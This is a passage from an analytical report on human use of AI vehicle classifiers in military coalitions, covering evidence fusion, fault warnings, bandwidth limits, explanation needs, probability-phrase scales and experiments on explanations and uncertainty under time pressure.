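Cumulative fusion is suitable when observers have independent evidence. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) gives the example of two observers who watch the same process during different periods. Coalition networks can easily break this condition. The camera might send its opinion to the analyst and to a partner's headquarters, which then forwards it as its own report.

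If the software treats the forwarded copy as new, it counts the camera's 18 observations as 36. The probability of a tank rises from 74% to 80% and the uncertainty falls from 0.08 to 0.05, although there are no new observations of the vehicle. With the damaged camera, the same error raises the probability from 46% to 53%, which is enough to change the answer. More copies would push the uncertainty toward zero. Double counting is especially harmful to the analyst because it lowers the uncertainty estimate, which should help the analyst recognize thin evidence.

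Software can discard duplicate reports if each report keeps the same identifier when others forward it. It could also use averaging fusion, which takes the mean of the evidence instead of the sum, so that two copies of one report count as one. But averaging would waste evidence from sensors that are independent.

The order in which reports arrive can also affect the fused estimate. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) points out that some of the operators give different results depending on how the software groups the reports. Suppose three reports contain 12, 3 and 3 observations in favour of "tank". Their average is 6. If the software averages the first two and then averages that result with the third, it gets 5.25 when the largest report comes first and 7.5 when it comes last. Two analysts who received the same reports in different orders over an unreliable network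 could therefore see different probabilities. Cumulative fusion avoids this because it adds the observations, and a sum doesn't depend on the order.

If the software has already fused a duplicate, it can subtract the extra evidence, provided it knows what the duplicate contributed. Jøsang's *Cumulative and Averaging Unfusion of Beliefs* describes how to remove one report's contribution from a combined opinion. If the partner's headquarters has mixed the camera's report with one from its own patrol and sends only the result, the analyst's software can't find the duplicate. The headquarters would have to list the reports it used.

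### When people know about the fault

Software can discount a faulty report with simple arithmetic, but a person who learns of a fault has to work out how to respond. Canadian experiments on displays showing the positions of friendly forces suggest that warning people about a fault may not be enough.

Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, had volunteers play an infantry soldier guarding a checkpoint in a modified video game. Figures came into view one at a time, and the players had to shoot enemies and spare friends. They could tell the two apart by uniforms, weapons and movements, and could also open a hand-held map that showed each friendly soldier as a blue dot. In a first experiment with 24 people, players shot at friends less often and at enemies more often with the map than with no aid.

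In a second experiment, the researchers delayed the map by 10 seconds. The 24 participants were laboratory employees, students and other people from local universities. The researchers discarded one person's data because of poor performance. Everyone completed four blocks in the same order: a real-time map, a delayed map without a warning, a delayed map with a warning, and a real-time map again.

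People shot at more than 90% of the enemies in every block. When the map was delayed, they shot at significantly more friends, and the warning made no significant difference (p = 0.822). When the map returned to real time, shots at friends fell to about their original level. Bryant and Smith found no significant change in how well people distinguished friends from enemies overall, but people became much more willing to shoot when the map was delayed.

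The warning probably didn't help because people couldn't easily correct the map. A soldier walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres in 10 seconds, so a friend might appear where the map showed no dot and look like an enemy. To correct for this, the player had to work out where each soldier had moved since their position was recorded, while the figure was crossing the screen. Ignoring the map and looking at the uniform would have been simpler, but few people may have managed to ignore a display that had just been accurate.

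In this experiment, the block without a warning always came first, so participants may have noticed the delay before anyone told them about it. If so, they knew nearly as much about it in the first block as in the second. The instructions stressed stopping every enemy, which may have encouraged shooting. The sample of 23 civilians was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from the warning. Still, the results suggest that a coalition shouldn't assume that disclosing a fault solves the problem.

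Position errors also matter less for some tasks. In *Blue force tracking for dismounted soldiers* (Ho, Tombu and colleagues, 2019), 36 people led a simulated infantry section to another unit that was under attack. Those with a position map engaged the enemy faster than those without one, and inaccuracies in the map did no measurable harm. In a second experiment, inaccurate tracking made people less confident about where friendly forces were, but no less accurate at locating them. A somewhat inaccurate map can still guide a unit to the right area, but deciding whether to shoot a particular person requires knowing that person's current position.

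*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a live-fire study of 12 military police soldiers, shows a similar limit to what a warning can do. In each run, the soldiers fired at pop-up targets, ten enemies and five friends, that differed only in their camouflage. Their goggles let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, and they knew before each run how reliable the identification aid was. At 60% reliability, the aid identified three of the five friends and answered "unknown" for the other two and for all ten enemies.

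| Light through the goggles | Friends shot at without the aid (of 60) | With the 60% aid | With the 100% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| 10% | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| 2% | 41 | 17 | 0 |

Even the unreliable 60% aid more than halved the number of friends shot at when soldiers wore the darkest goggles, but only the friends it identified seem to have benefited. In each row, it failed to identify 24 of the 60 friends. No soldier shot at more than two friends in any run with this aid, so soldiers presumably held their fire whenever it identified a friend. If so, soldiers in the darkest goggles shot at 17 of the 24 unidentified friends (71%), compared with 68% of all friends when they had no aid.

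Knowing that the aid was only 60% reliable therefore doesn't seem to have protected the friends it missed. The soldiers weren't necessarily careless, since ten of the twelve targets marked "unknown" were enemies, and through the darkest goggles they could barely see the camouflage that distinguished the two friends. They also said they relied more on the aid and less on their eyes as their vision got worse. With only 12 soldiers, small differences between these percentages mean little.

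As with the Canadian rifle aid, a single reliability figure couldn't show which of the unidentified targets were friends. A fault warning is more useful if it comes with a correction or another source of information. For example, the delayed map could have drawn a 15-metre circle around each dot to show where the friend might be. This would need testing, but it would replace a calculation people had to do in their heads.

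### What a small device and a weak link allow

Many of the remedies in this report need computing power or a connection that units near the front may not have. In an August 2026 interview with Federal News Network, Ian Kalin, chief executive of TurbineOne, estimated that about 80% of national security professionals can't use AI tools that depend on the cloud. He gave no data, and his company offers AI for frontline use, so he has an interest in the problem looking large. Still, a unit that has to keep its radios silent can't send photographs to a remote computer.

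If the vehicle classifier takes half a second per image on a small device, it needs 20 seconds for forty vehicles. An ensemble of five such networks would need 100 seconds and about five times the memory. A distance measure or a single network trained to imitate an ensemble would avoid most of the extra time and memory.

Another compromise is to run the full ensemble only on vehicles that the single network classifies with low confidence. This saves time, but the ensemble would not run on a striped truck that the single network labels a tank with high confidence. The distance measure could flag some other vehicles, such as those with unfamiliar paint, and the analyst could add any that look suspicious.

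A degraded network also limits how quickly messages can be sent. The table shows how long various messages would take over a slow radio link (2,400 bits per second), ignoring errors and the extra data needed for routing and encryption.

| Message | Size | One vehicle | Forty vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, opinion, time, place, sensor and fault code | 30 bytes | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Heat map as a 14 by 14 grid | 196 bytes | 0.7 seconds | 26 seconds |
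| Written paragraph | 600 bytes | 2 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Small cropped photograph | 5,000 bytes | 17 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Full photograph | 1 million bytes | 56 minutes | 37 hours |

Sending full photographs to a remote computer is impossible on this link. If ten posts share it, forty paragraphs from each would take 13 minutes to send, while the short messages would take 40 seconds. A heat map is small, but it means little without the photograph underneath, so the analyst needs both. It would be reasonable to send short messages for every vehicle and a cropped photograph with a heat map only when someone asks for it.

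In *Meta-Uncertainty and Its Implications for Military Communications*, Hammond argues against leaving out explanatory content, because the receiver then has to guess what the information means. He modelled two scenarios and found that this additional uncertainty can make decisions worse. A coalition that sends only the label and one percentage to save space takes this risk. Hammond suggests that the receiver could calculate the probability of each possible interpretation, but he didn't test the idea on people.

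An analyst who receives only "tank, 74%" can't tell whether the message combines camera and microphone data, repeats an earlier report, or describes a vehicle that left ten minutes ago. Sending the two sensors' estimates separately, with their times and identifiers, would take about 60 bytes. If a technician then discovered that the camera was damaged, the analyst's device could revise the 74% to 46% without using the network again.

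## AI services shared between coalition partners

An analyst who has used one vehicle classifier for a year may know its weaknesses well, but that knowledge can do harm if the network then connects them to a partner's classifier. Suppose the analyst is used to overriding the first classifier on vehicles with camouflage that confuses it. The partner's classifier, trained on photographs from another region, labels these vehicles as accurately as ordinary ones, but it is right on only 40 of 100 other vehicles that are parked under trees. Both classifiers label 895 of 1,000 vehicles correctly. The analyst, who is right on 80% of each group, keeps overriding labels on camouflaged vehicles out of habit, and the team gets 88.0% right. Accepting every label from the partner's classifier would give 89.5%, and overriding only under trees would give 93.5%.

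An updated classifier can cause the same problem, but its developers have both versions and can compare them. In a coalition, each partner may have only its own classifier, in which case nobody can warn the analyst that the errors now involve trees instead of camouflage.

### Whether training together would be enough

Allies exercise together regularly and could use the exercises to learn one another's software. This counts against Premise 2, that people in a coalition operation have little chance to learn an AI system's errors through training or use. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), describes training as critical for helping users calibrate their trust under different conditions. It calls for the training to include unusual cases that put the human-AI team under strain.

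Exercises work well for teaching analysts a partner's display, but analysts learn a classifier's error boundary slowly this way. In a session with 50 vehicles, about five would be under trees. The partner's classifier would get about three of these wrong, along with two of the others, so the analyst would have five errors to infer the pattern from. If five partners each brought four AI services, every analyst would need twenty such sessions, and more after each update.

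Common testing would find the weakness faster, because partners could run every service on the same thousands of images, but it would test the software without the person using it. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) reports that significant gaps remain in the ability to test human-machine teams reliably. Test results can also go out of date. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), agentic AI, which plans and carries out several steps by itself, challenges testing assumptions such as repeatable behaviour and up-to-date evidence. A classifier that nobody retrains is easier to test, at least while the images stay similar.

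Partners probably won't all use the same classifier, though doing so would mostly solve the problem. *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a paper on UK defence, calls for AI that works across a set of partners while leaving the UK able to operate alone.

Documentation is the easiest remedy. One sentence about the trees would help from the first vehicle, like the briefing on camouflage. Premise 2 therefore seems too strong for a standing alliance that tests its software and documents the results. It is much more plausible for a coalition that formed last week or a service that has changed since the last exercise. DAIS ITA expected military AI to keep learning during operations, which would make even recent documentation unreliable.

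### Who needs which explanation

Even accurate documentation has to suit its reader. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without asking to whom. They describe six roles people can have in relation to an AI system. In one of their scenarios, an AI system spread across several coalition partners helps to recognise a person the coalition wants to kill or capture. The partners' staff and contractors create the system, analysts operate it, and the mission commander decides. The target is the subject of the decision, and other persons of interest and their associates are in the training data. If a tribunal later reviews the order, its jurors are the examiners.

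Suppose a commander orders a strike on C because the classifier labelled it a tank, and investigators later ask why the coalition fired on a truck. Four people then need different information about the same label:

| Person | Question | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Why does the network treat stripes as a sign of a tank? | The training images and the network's behaviour on many test images |
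| Analyst | Does this label depend on something misleading? | "With plain paint, the label would have been truck" |
| Commander | Is the evidence good enough to act on? | "One camera, relying on paint, with no second source" |
| Investigator | What did the analyst and commander see at the time? | The stored image, label, explanation and software version |

The 2018 paper distinguishes explainability, which concerns the reasons for an output, from transparency, which concerns the system's inner workings and training data. People who build or examine the system need both. A commander who doesn't operate it would probably gain little from transparency.

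The investigator's needs are the hardest for a coalition to meet. According to Tomsett and colleagues, an explanation produced afterwards should be identical to the one given at the time. To test whether a plain truck would have been classified differently, an investigator also needs the classifier to respond as it did then. This is impossible if the partner retrained it overnight and kept no copy of the old version. Partners should therefore agree before an operation who will keep old versions and for how long.

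Roles are only a rough guide to what a person needs. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based frameworks for treating roles as fairly static and for confusing expertise with the need for an explanation. At a remote post, the analyst may also make the decisions. An engineer who built one partner's classifier is only a user of another partner's.

Preece and Cerutti suggest packing the information for everyone into one "explanation object" with three layers, from which each recipient takes what they need. The first layer is tied to the model's internal states, the second relates features of the input to the output in terms a person can follow, and the third refers to policies or other context that should give the recipient confidence. A partner could keep the first layer secret and share the other two, but an analyst who received only those two could not check that the readable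 explanation matches what the network did.

### Probability words that change at the border

A commander may receive the classifier's output as a probability phrase in an analyst's report, and allies define these phrases differently. The US ranges below come from Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), the standard for US intelligence analysis. The UK ranges come from the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, and the NATO ranges from the 2016 edition of AJP-2.1, the alliance's doctrine on intelligence procedures. Software that converts between the scales should record which editions it uses, since any of the scales may change.

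| US | UK | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% | Highly likely: over 90% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | (no separate term) |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | Likely: 60–90% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% | Even chance: 40–60% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 10–40% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | (no separate term) |
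| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: 0–5% | Highly unlikely: under 10% |

The UK and NATO ranges for "highly likely" do not overlap. Suppose a UK analyst reports forty vehicles as highly likely to be tanks, each with a probability of 85%. About six of them are not tanks. A reader at a NATO headquarters takes the phrase to mean over 90% and expects fewer than four mistakes. If the commander acts only on probabilities above 90%, all forty vehicles will appear to qualify, although none does.

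The UK scale also has gaps. An estimate of 78% is "likely" on the US and NATO scales but falls between two UK terms, so software would have to round it up or down.

The word "confidence" causes a separate confusion. In US intelligence reports, it describes how good the basis for a judgement is, and under Directive 203, analysts are not to combine it with a likelihood in the same sentence. A classifier's "95% confidence" is a likelihood, whereas the intelligence term is closer to epistemic uncertainty. For D, the classifier might give "tank" 95% although it has learned nothing relevant about the paint. An analyst who passed this on as "high confidence" would be telling the commander that the evidence is good.

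Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating Sender-Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities*, tested probabilities expressed in words, numbers or both on 1,202 people. Readers' interpretations matched the official scale more closely when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. Adding words to numbers did not improve the match.

The position of the numbers matters too. *Verbal Probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the US scale with 924 people online. On average, their interpretations matched the scale 32% of the time without any guide and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets after each phrase. A pop-up box or a link to the full table did not help much. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), a study of climate reports, found a similar benefit from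 adding ranges across 24 countries and 17 languages.

These experiments measured how people interpret a phrase, and interpreting it more accurately does not guarantee better decisions. Professional analysts also know their own scale better than the public does. That could make misreading more likely in a coalition, because the NATO reader in the example misreads the phrase by correctly applying NATO's scale. It would be safest for an AI service to always send the number, even when it also sends a word.

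### Explaining without giving away secrets

The enemy would also like an explanation. In the 2018 scenario, the target wants to know how to avoid recognition, which is the opposite of what the commander wants. The best explanation of C for the analyst, the contrast about plain paint, is also the best one for the enemy, who would learn to disguise trucks as tanks by painting stripes on them. Other explanations expose other things:

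| Explanation for C | What it could expose | What a partner could share instead |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training photographs | Where the partner's sensors were and how much detail they record | A description, such as "striped tanks seen from the side" |
| Heat map over the photograph | The camera's position and quality | A list of the highlighted parts |
| Contrast about paint | How to fool the classifier | A warning to confirm the label by other means |
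| Written reason that cites a report | A human source | The reason without the source, plus a reliability grade |

The substitutes are less useful to the analyst. An analyst who sees only a warning to confirm the label can't apply what they know about enemy camouflage. A description of the highlighted parts keeps more of the benefit, but an enemy may also learn more from it.

Explanations that look harmless individually can together reveal a serious amount about a classifier. To fool a classifier, an attacker looks for small changes to an image that change the classifier's score. If the classifier returns only labels and scores, the simplest method is to change one pixel at a time, which takes 40,000 queries for an image of 200 by 200 pixels. A heat map based on the network's gradients can show the important pixels after one query. DAIS ITA researchers showed that explanations let attackers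 succeed with fewer queries. They also proposed a defence based on differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise, and reported that it reduced the attacker's advantage while keeping the explanations faithful. This was laboratory work, and a coalition would have to check that analysts could still spot a problem like C's despite the noise.

Partners can avoid much of this by sharing evidence about the classifier instead of its inner workings. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, centres on explicit claims about a system, each supported by evidence such as test reports or records of the training data's origin. One claim might be that the classifier is right on 95% of vehicles in the open and 40% under trees, and has not been tested in snow. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising UK guidance for industry, describes similar documents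 called model cards, data cards and system cards. Model cards alone do not cover the risks of the wider system.

Common tests fit this approach well. Each partner could run its own classifier on the same images and share only its score for each group of vehicles, without revealing its model or training photographs. A list of a classifier's weak spots would still be valuable to an enemy, but a few sentences are easier to protect than thousands of explanations crossing a network, and only the classifier's users need to see the list.

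### Letting people correct the system

In *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams*, Braines, Cerutti and colleagues (2020) describe a design in which the AI gives the analyst explanations and the analyst can tell the AI things it doesn't know. They call the second capability "tellability", which means that a person can give a system new information in human terms and the system can use it without retraining.

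Cogni-Sketch is a graphical workspace. In one example, a user connects a UK camera in a nightclub to a neural network trained to recognise general human activities. The network keeps reporting "shotput" and "hammer throw". The user marks these reports as regular for that camera, so other software ignores them.

This is quick and needs no programming, but it only filters the network's output. If somebody threw a grenade in the nightclub and the network labelled it "shotput", the filter would presumably hide that label too. A cautious version would limit each correction to certain hours or conditions and show who made it.

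In a second example, the user defines a bomb attack as a combination of sounds, such as an explosion and a siren, with limits on time and place. The software turns the definition into logical rules that it can pass to partners. An analyst could similarly enter the rule "if a tank label depends mainly on stripes, mark it as unconfirmed". The rule would catch C and warn everyone who received it, but only if the software could tell that the label depended on stripes.

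Preece and Cerutti describe a case where human knowledge is essential. A camera in a marketplace detects what looks like violence and microphones pick up rhythmic chanting, but an experienced person recognises a harmless local dance. A partner from the region is more likely to have this knowledge, so although working in a coalition can make an AI service less familiar to its users, it can also make the service more useful.

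DAIS researchers also built the Situational Understanding Explorer, a map-based platform for experiments described in *An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding* (Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues, 2020). It marks each sensor with its owner's flag and colours events by the system's confidence that something significant is happening. For a detected shooting, it highlights the gunman in the video and shows whether the picture or the sound contributed more. It can also link events from several sensors into one larger event and show the reasoning.

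The platform served as the front end for two of the technical demonstrations, which used real video and sound from earlier live exercises. In *Coalition Situational Understanding Via Adaptive, Trusted and Resilient Distributed Artificial Intelligence Analytics*, Preece, Braines and colleagues (2021) combined explanations with both kinds of uncertainty in a case study of a coordinated urban attack, based on a NATO exercise scenario. In DAIS ITA trials, systems that let people add rules about patterns of activity needed up to 100 times less labelled training data.

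There is almost no evidence on users. Braines and colleagues planned one study with a large online group and a smaller one with experts such as intelligence analysts. Barrett-Powell and colleagues also left experiments with people to future work. In its final report, DAIS ITA still listed testing Cogni-Sketch's value to different teams as the next step. The report mentions an experiment in which soldiers representing parts of a US-UK brigade used a related planning tool, but gives only "anecdotal evidence" that it helped them notice inconsistent assumptions. So the programme showed that the software could exchange explanations and corrections, but not that analysts would understand a partner's AI sooner or make fewer mistakes with it.

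### What official policy requires

In October 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, which it revised in July 2024, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. One is that AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent. A NATO review board has been developing a certification standard, which could eventually help partners accept one another's test results.

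JSP 936 is more detailed. Teams must identify everyone who interacts with a system and work out how much understanding each group needs, and explanations should suit those groups. When security or privacy prevents full visibility, teams should find another way to provide enough understanding. But the Ministry of Defence accepts that explaining an individual decision can be difficult or impossible. It says that a system's effectiveness and performance are what matter, which makes testing critical. Test results are a reasonable basis for deciding whether to deploy the vehicle classifier, but they are much less help to the analyst deciding whether to believe the label on C.

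Before UK forces use a partner's AI, a Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that it meets UK policy. This check could keep out a badly tested classifier, but it doesn't ensure that the analyst knows about the trees.

The UK has made some progress since 2024, when the directive described itself as an "ideal end state" because many supporting tools were unfinished. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that every major organisation in the ministry has now appointed a responsible officer. According to *Supporting Resources*, a page for defence project teams, the more detailed second part of the directive is not generally available to the public. In May 2026, an article from the industry body techUK described oversight as fragmented, with no single approved framework for models.

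US policy is less specific about explanations. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles call for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of AI. Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) requires the interfaces of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, but a classifier that only advises an analyst may fall outside the directive. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises both the US directive and the UK's 2024 guidance for not specifying how their principles apply to modern, adaptive weapons. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) warns that many AI components are only partly interpretable, which makes certification and human accountability harder.

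The US and UK governments now want to adopt AI faster. A Pentagon strategy of January 2026 prioritised rapid adoption, and in June the UK Defence Secretary and senior leaders wrote to staff about adopting AI faster than adversaries (*Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, 2026). Unless joint training and testing also speed up, more analysts will first encounter a partner's AI during an operation.

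## Both aids together under time pressure

Explanations and uncertainty estimates might each make up for a weakness in the other. An explanation could expose the confident error on C, the striped truck. High uncertainty on D, with its new camouflage, would give the analyst reason to ignore an explanation that may mean nothing. Premise 6 requires people to use both aids under pressure.

Time pressure makes it harder to use both aids together. An analyst in a hurry will probably read explanations only for labels with high uncertainty, such as D, and skip those for labels like C. Reading 1,000 explanations at five seconds each would take 83 minutes.

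### When a second warning helps

Even with plenty of time, using both aids is not always better than using one. Suppose the classifier mislabels 105 of 1,000 vehicles, high uncertainty flags 60% of these errors, and the explanation looks suspicious for 40% of them. Each aid also raises a false alarm on 10% of the 895 correct labels, and the two aids are independent. The analyst checks every flagged vehicle and accepts the other labels.

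| Warnings used | Vehicles to check | Errors flagged | Accuracy if checks are 80% right | Accuracy if checks are 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Explanation only | 132 | 42 | 91.1% | 93.0% |
| Uncertainty only | 153 | 63 | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| Both | 250 | 80 | 92.5% | 96.2% |

If the analyst checks by looking at the image again and is right 80% of the time, both aids together do slightly worse than uncertainty alone. Adding the explanation helps catch 17 more errors, but the analyst also has to check 81 more correct labels and gets about 16 of them wrong. Using both aids is better if the analyst has a more accurate check, such as a second sensor. Assuming that the two aids are independent is also generous, because both usually come from the same network.

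Some methods combine the aids more closely by explaining the uncertainty itself. In *Getting a CLUE* (2020), Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues look for a small change to the input that would make the model more certain. For an image $x_0$, their method searches for a similar image $x$ that minimises

$$H(y \mid x) + d(x, x_0)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty of the prediction for $x$ and $d$ measures how far $x$ is from the original. A second model, which has learned what realistic images look like, restricts the search to plausible ones. For D, the result might be the same vehicle in plain paint, which would tell the analyst that the paint is the problem. If the result were the same vehicle seen from the side, the analyst would ask for another angle. But the second model learns from the same photographs as the classifier, so it may be unable to reproduce D accurately in the first place.

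Other methods estimate how uncertain an explanation is. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, put a range around the importance of each feature. The analyst might learn that paint accounts for 50% to 70% of the evidence for one label and 10% to 90% for another, a range too wide to be useful. A narrow range shows that the estimate is stable, as it would be for C, but it doesn't show that relying on paint is a mistake.

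### The Army's transparency experiments

The US Army's laboratory has tested displays that combine reasons with uncertainty. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency*, proposed that an AI agent should provide information at three levels. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing or proposing, level 2 its reasons, and level 3 what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is. A drone planner might report:

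| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Send drone 2 to photograph D" |
| 2 | "It is the closest drone with a working camera" |
| 3 | "It should arrive in four minutes, with a 70% chance of a clear picture" |

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Thirty people directed several unmanned vehicles, and software suggested a preferred plan and a backup for each mission. In three of every eight missions, the preferred plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Each participant completed one block of missions with level 1 only, one with levels 1 and 2, and one with all three.

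Performance and trust rose with each added level, while workload and response time did not. This is probably the most encouraging result for premise 6. The software's errors resembled the one on C, since people could catch them by comparing its reasons with information that only they had. However, level 3 added predictions and uncertainty estimates together, so the experiment can't show whether the uncertainty estimates helped.

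A later experiment separated the two aids. Stowers and colleagues summarised both experiments in *Insights into Human-Agent Teaming* (2017) and concluded that transparency improved performance, usability and trust overall, but that displaying uncertainty might reduce usability and trust. Lower trust may be the right response to an uncertain plan, but lower usability is a more serious problem for an analyst with forty vehicles to get through.

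More detailed explanations don't always help. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Wright, Chen and colleagues had people guide a three-vehicle convoy while watching for threats and answering messages. A route planner suggested changes and was right 66% of the time. People who saw brief reasons for its suggestions performed better and accepted fewer bad ones than people who saw no reasons. People who saw more detailed reasons did worse than those who saw the brief ones.

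### Explanations and uncertainty in one display

*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) studies a visual explanation that includes uncertainty. It shows a set of images as dots on a map, marks the uncertain ones, and displays some of them as examples. An image counts as uncertain if the classifier's prediction for it has low confidence or if a small manipulation could easily make the classifier mislabel it.

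In the study, 196 online participants imagined choosing an AI system to read handwritten digits. All of them rated two classifiers from their accuracy figures, and 100 of them also used the maps to rate two more classifiers that were equally accurate. One of these was uncertain about badly written digits, which is sensible, and the other was uncertain about neat ones. Participants trusted the first more, giving it an average rating of 2.91 against 3.51 for the other on a six-point scale where 1 meant the most trust.

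The sensible classifier had far fewer uncertain images, which may explain people's preference for it more simply than an ability to recognise good uncertainty estimates. Of the 85 people who explained their ratings, 36 went by the amount of uncertainty and 29 by the individual examples. Someone who only counts uncertain images would also prefer a classifier that is confident about everything, including D.

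People were no more satisfied with the maps than with plain accuracy figures, and they did not trust the maps more. Newen and colleagues report that people mistrusted the maps significantly more, but the p-value was 0.070, above the study's threshold of 0.05. The study measured only ratings, so it doesn't show whether the maps would have helped anyone catch more errors.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, measured decisions in a trivia tournament they ran with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question they analysed, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI agents, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and chose a final answer. This produced 1,440 decisions.

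The teams' own answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI agent was right 59.4% of the time, and the final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Always picking the better of the two AI answers, which nobody could do in practice, would have given 77.6%.

In one question, the team had to name the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, and its explanation contained sound reasoning followed by an arithmetic mistake. The other agent correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87% confidence. The team kept its own answer of nitrogen. An analyst could in principle catch C the same way, by finding a flaw in the explanation for a confident label.

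Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with a 12% increase in how often people abandoned a wrong answer. When people and AI disagreed, using confidence to choose between their answers gave accuracy close to chance, and teams rarely gave confidence as the reason for their choice. This was partly because different developers had built the agents, so 93% confidence from one agent was not comparable with 87% from another. Coalition partners' classifiers could easily have the same problem.

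The 12% figure is correlational, as Gor and colleagues acknowledge. Better agents may cite more evidence, or cite it mostly on easier questions. In the tournament, the best predictors of a correct answer were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question and whether its reasoning was coherent, but people's choices more closely followed surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations.

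The players were also prone to confirmation bias. When one AI agent agreed with a team's wrong answer and another gave the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. If the analyst thinks D is a tank and one of two classifiers agrees, a good explanation from the other may not change the analyst's mind.

These teams did better than the average human-AI team in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone discussed under premise 1. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. They did 0.46 better when the person was the more accurate of the two, and 0.54 worse when the AI was. Whether the AI provided an explanation or a confidence figure made no significant difference.

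That last finding is only moderate evidence against the two aids. It comes from comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and an average can hide a useful aid among many poor ones. The trivia teams may have done well because the organisers chose questions on which people and AI had different strengths. That would fit the vehicle example, where the analyst gains most on vehicles that confuse only the classifier.

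### What a deadline changes

None of these studies gave people both aids and compared those under a tight deadline with those without a deadline. The closest evidence comes from research on when to show AI advice.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click to see the advice. These obstacles reduced over-reliance on the AI, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

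The 30-second version would be impractical for forty vehicles because the waiting alone adds 20 minutes. Deciding first takes less time, just under seven minutes if the analyst needs ten seconds to judge each vehicle. But an analyst with only ten minutes in total would then have about five seconds per vehicle left for the label, the uncertainty estimate and the explanation.

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of deadlines in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. People solved logic puzzles about treating sick aliens, with AI advice that appeared either at the start or after they gave a first answer. Time pressure changed which kind of help was more beneficial, so results from people with unlimited time may not apply to military operations. People who tended to over-rely on the AI also used the kinds of help differently from those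 who didn't.

A possible compromise is to give people more time when the AI's confidence is low and less when it is high. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), including Tomsett from the coalition programme, tested this in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. Combined with an explanation, this timing made people better at rejecting the AI's wrong, low-confidence answers.

With ten minutes to check forty vehicles, the analyst could spend 35 seconds on each of the eight most uncertain labels and ten seconds on each of the others. This seems better than spending 15 seconds on each, and it should help with D if the uncertainty estimate works, but it leaves less time for C. Developers could reserve some time for a random sample of the confident labels, but a sample of four out of 32 would include C only one time in eight.

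### Patriot, Maven and DASH 2

In one of the Patriot accidents of 2003, a US crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. It shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both people aboard. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the system classified the Tornado from its flight path as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The aircraft did not respond to the signal used to check whether it was friendly. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the US, which made it harder to get a second opinion.

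A short explanation, such as "missile, because it is descending fast towards you", might have helped, since a crew that expected returning aircraft could have recognised the pattern. But according to the summary, the crew's training had focused on recognising threats, not on spotting false alarms. In that minute, the crew could just as well have taken the explanation as confirmation of a missile.

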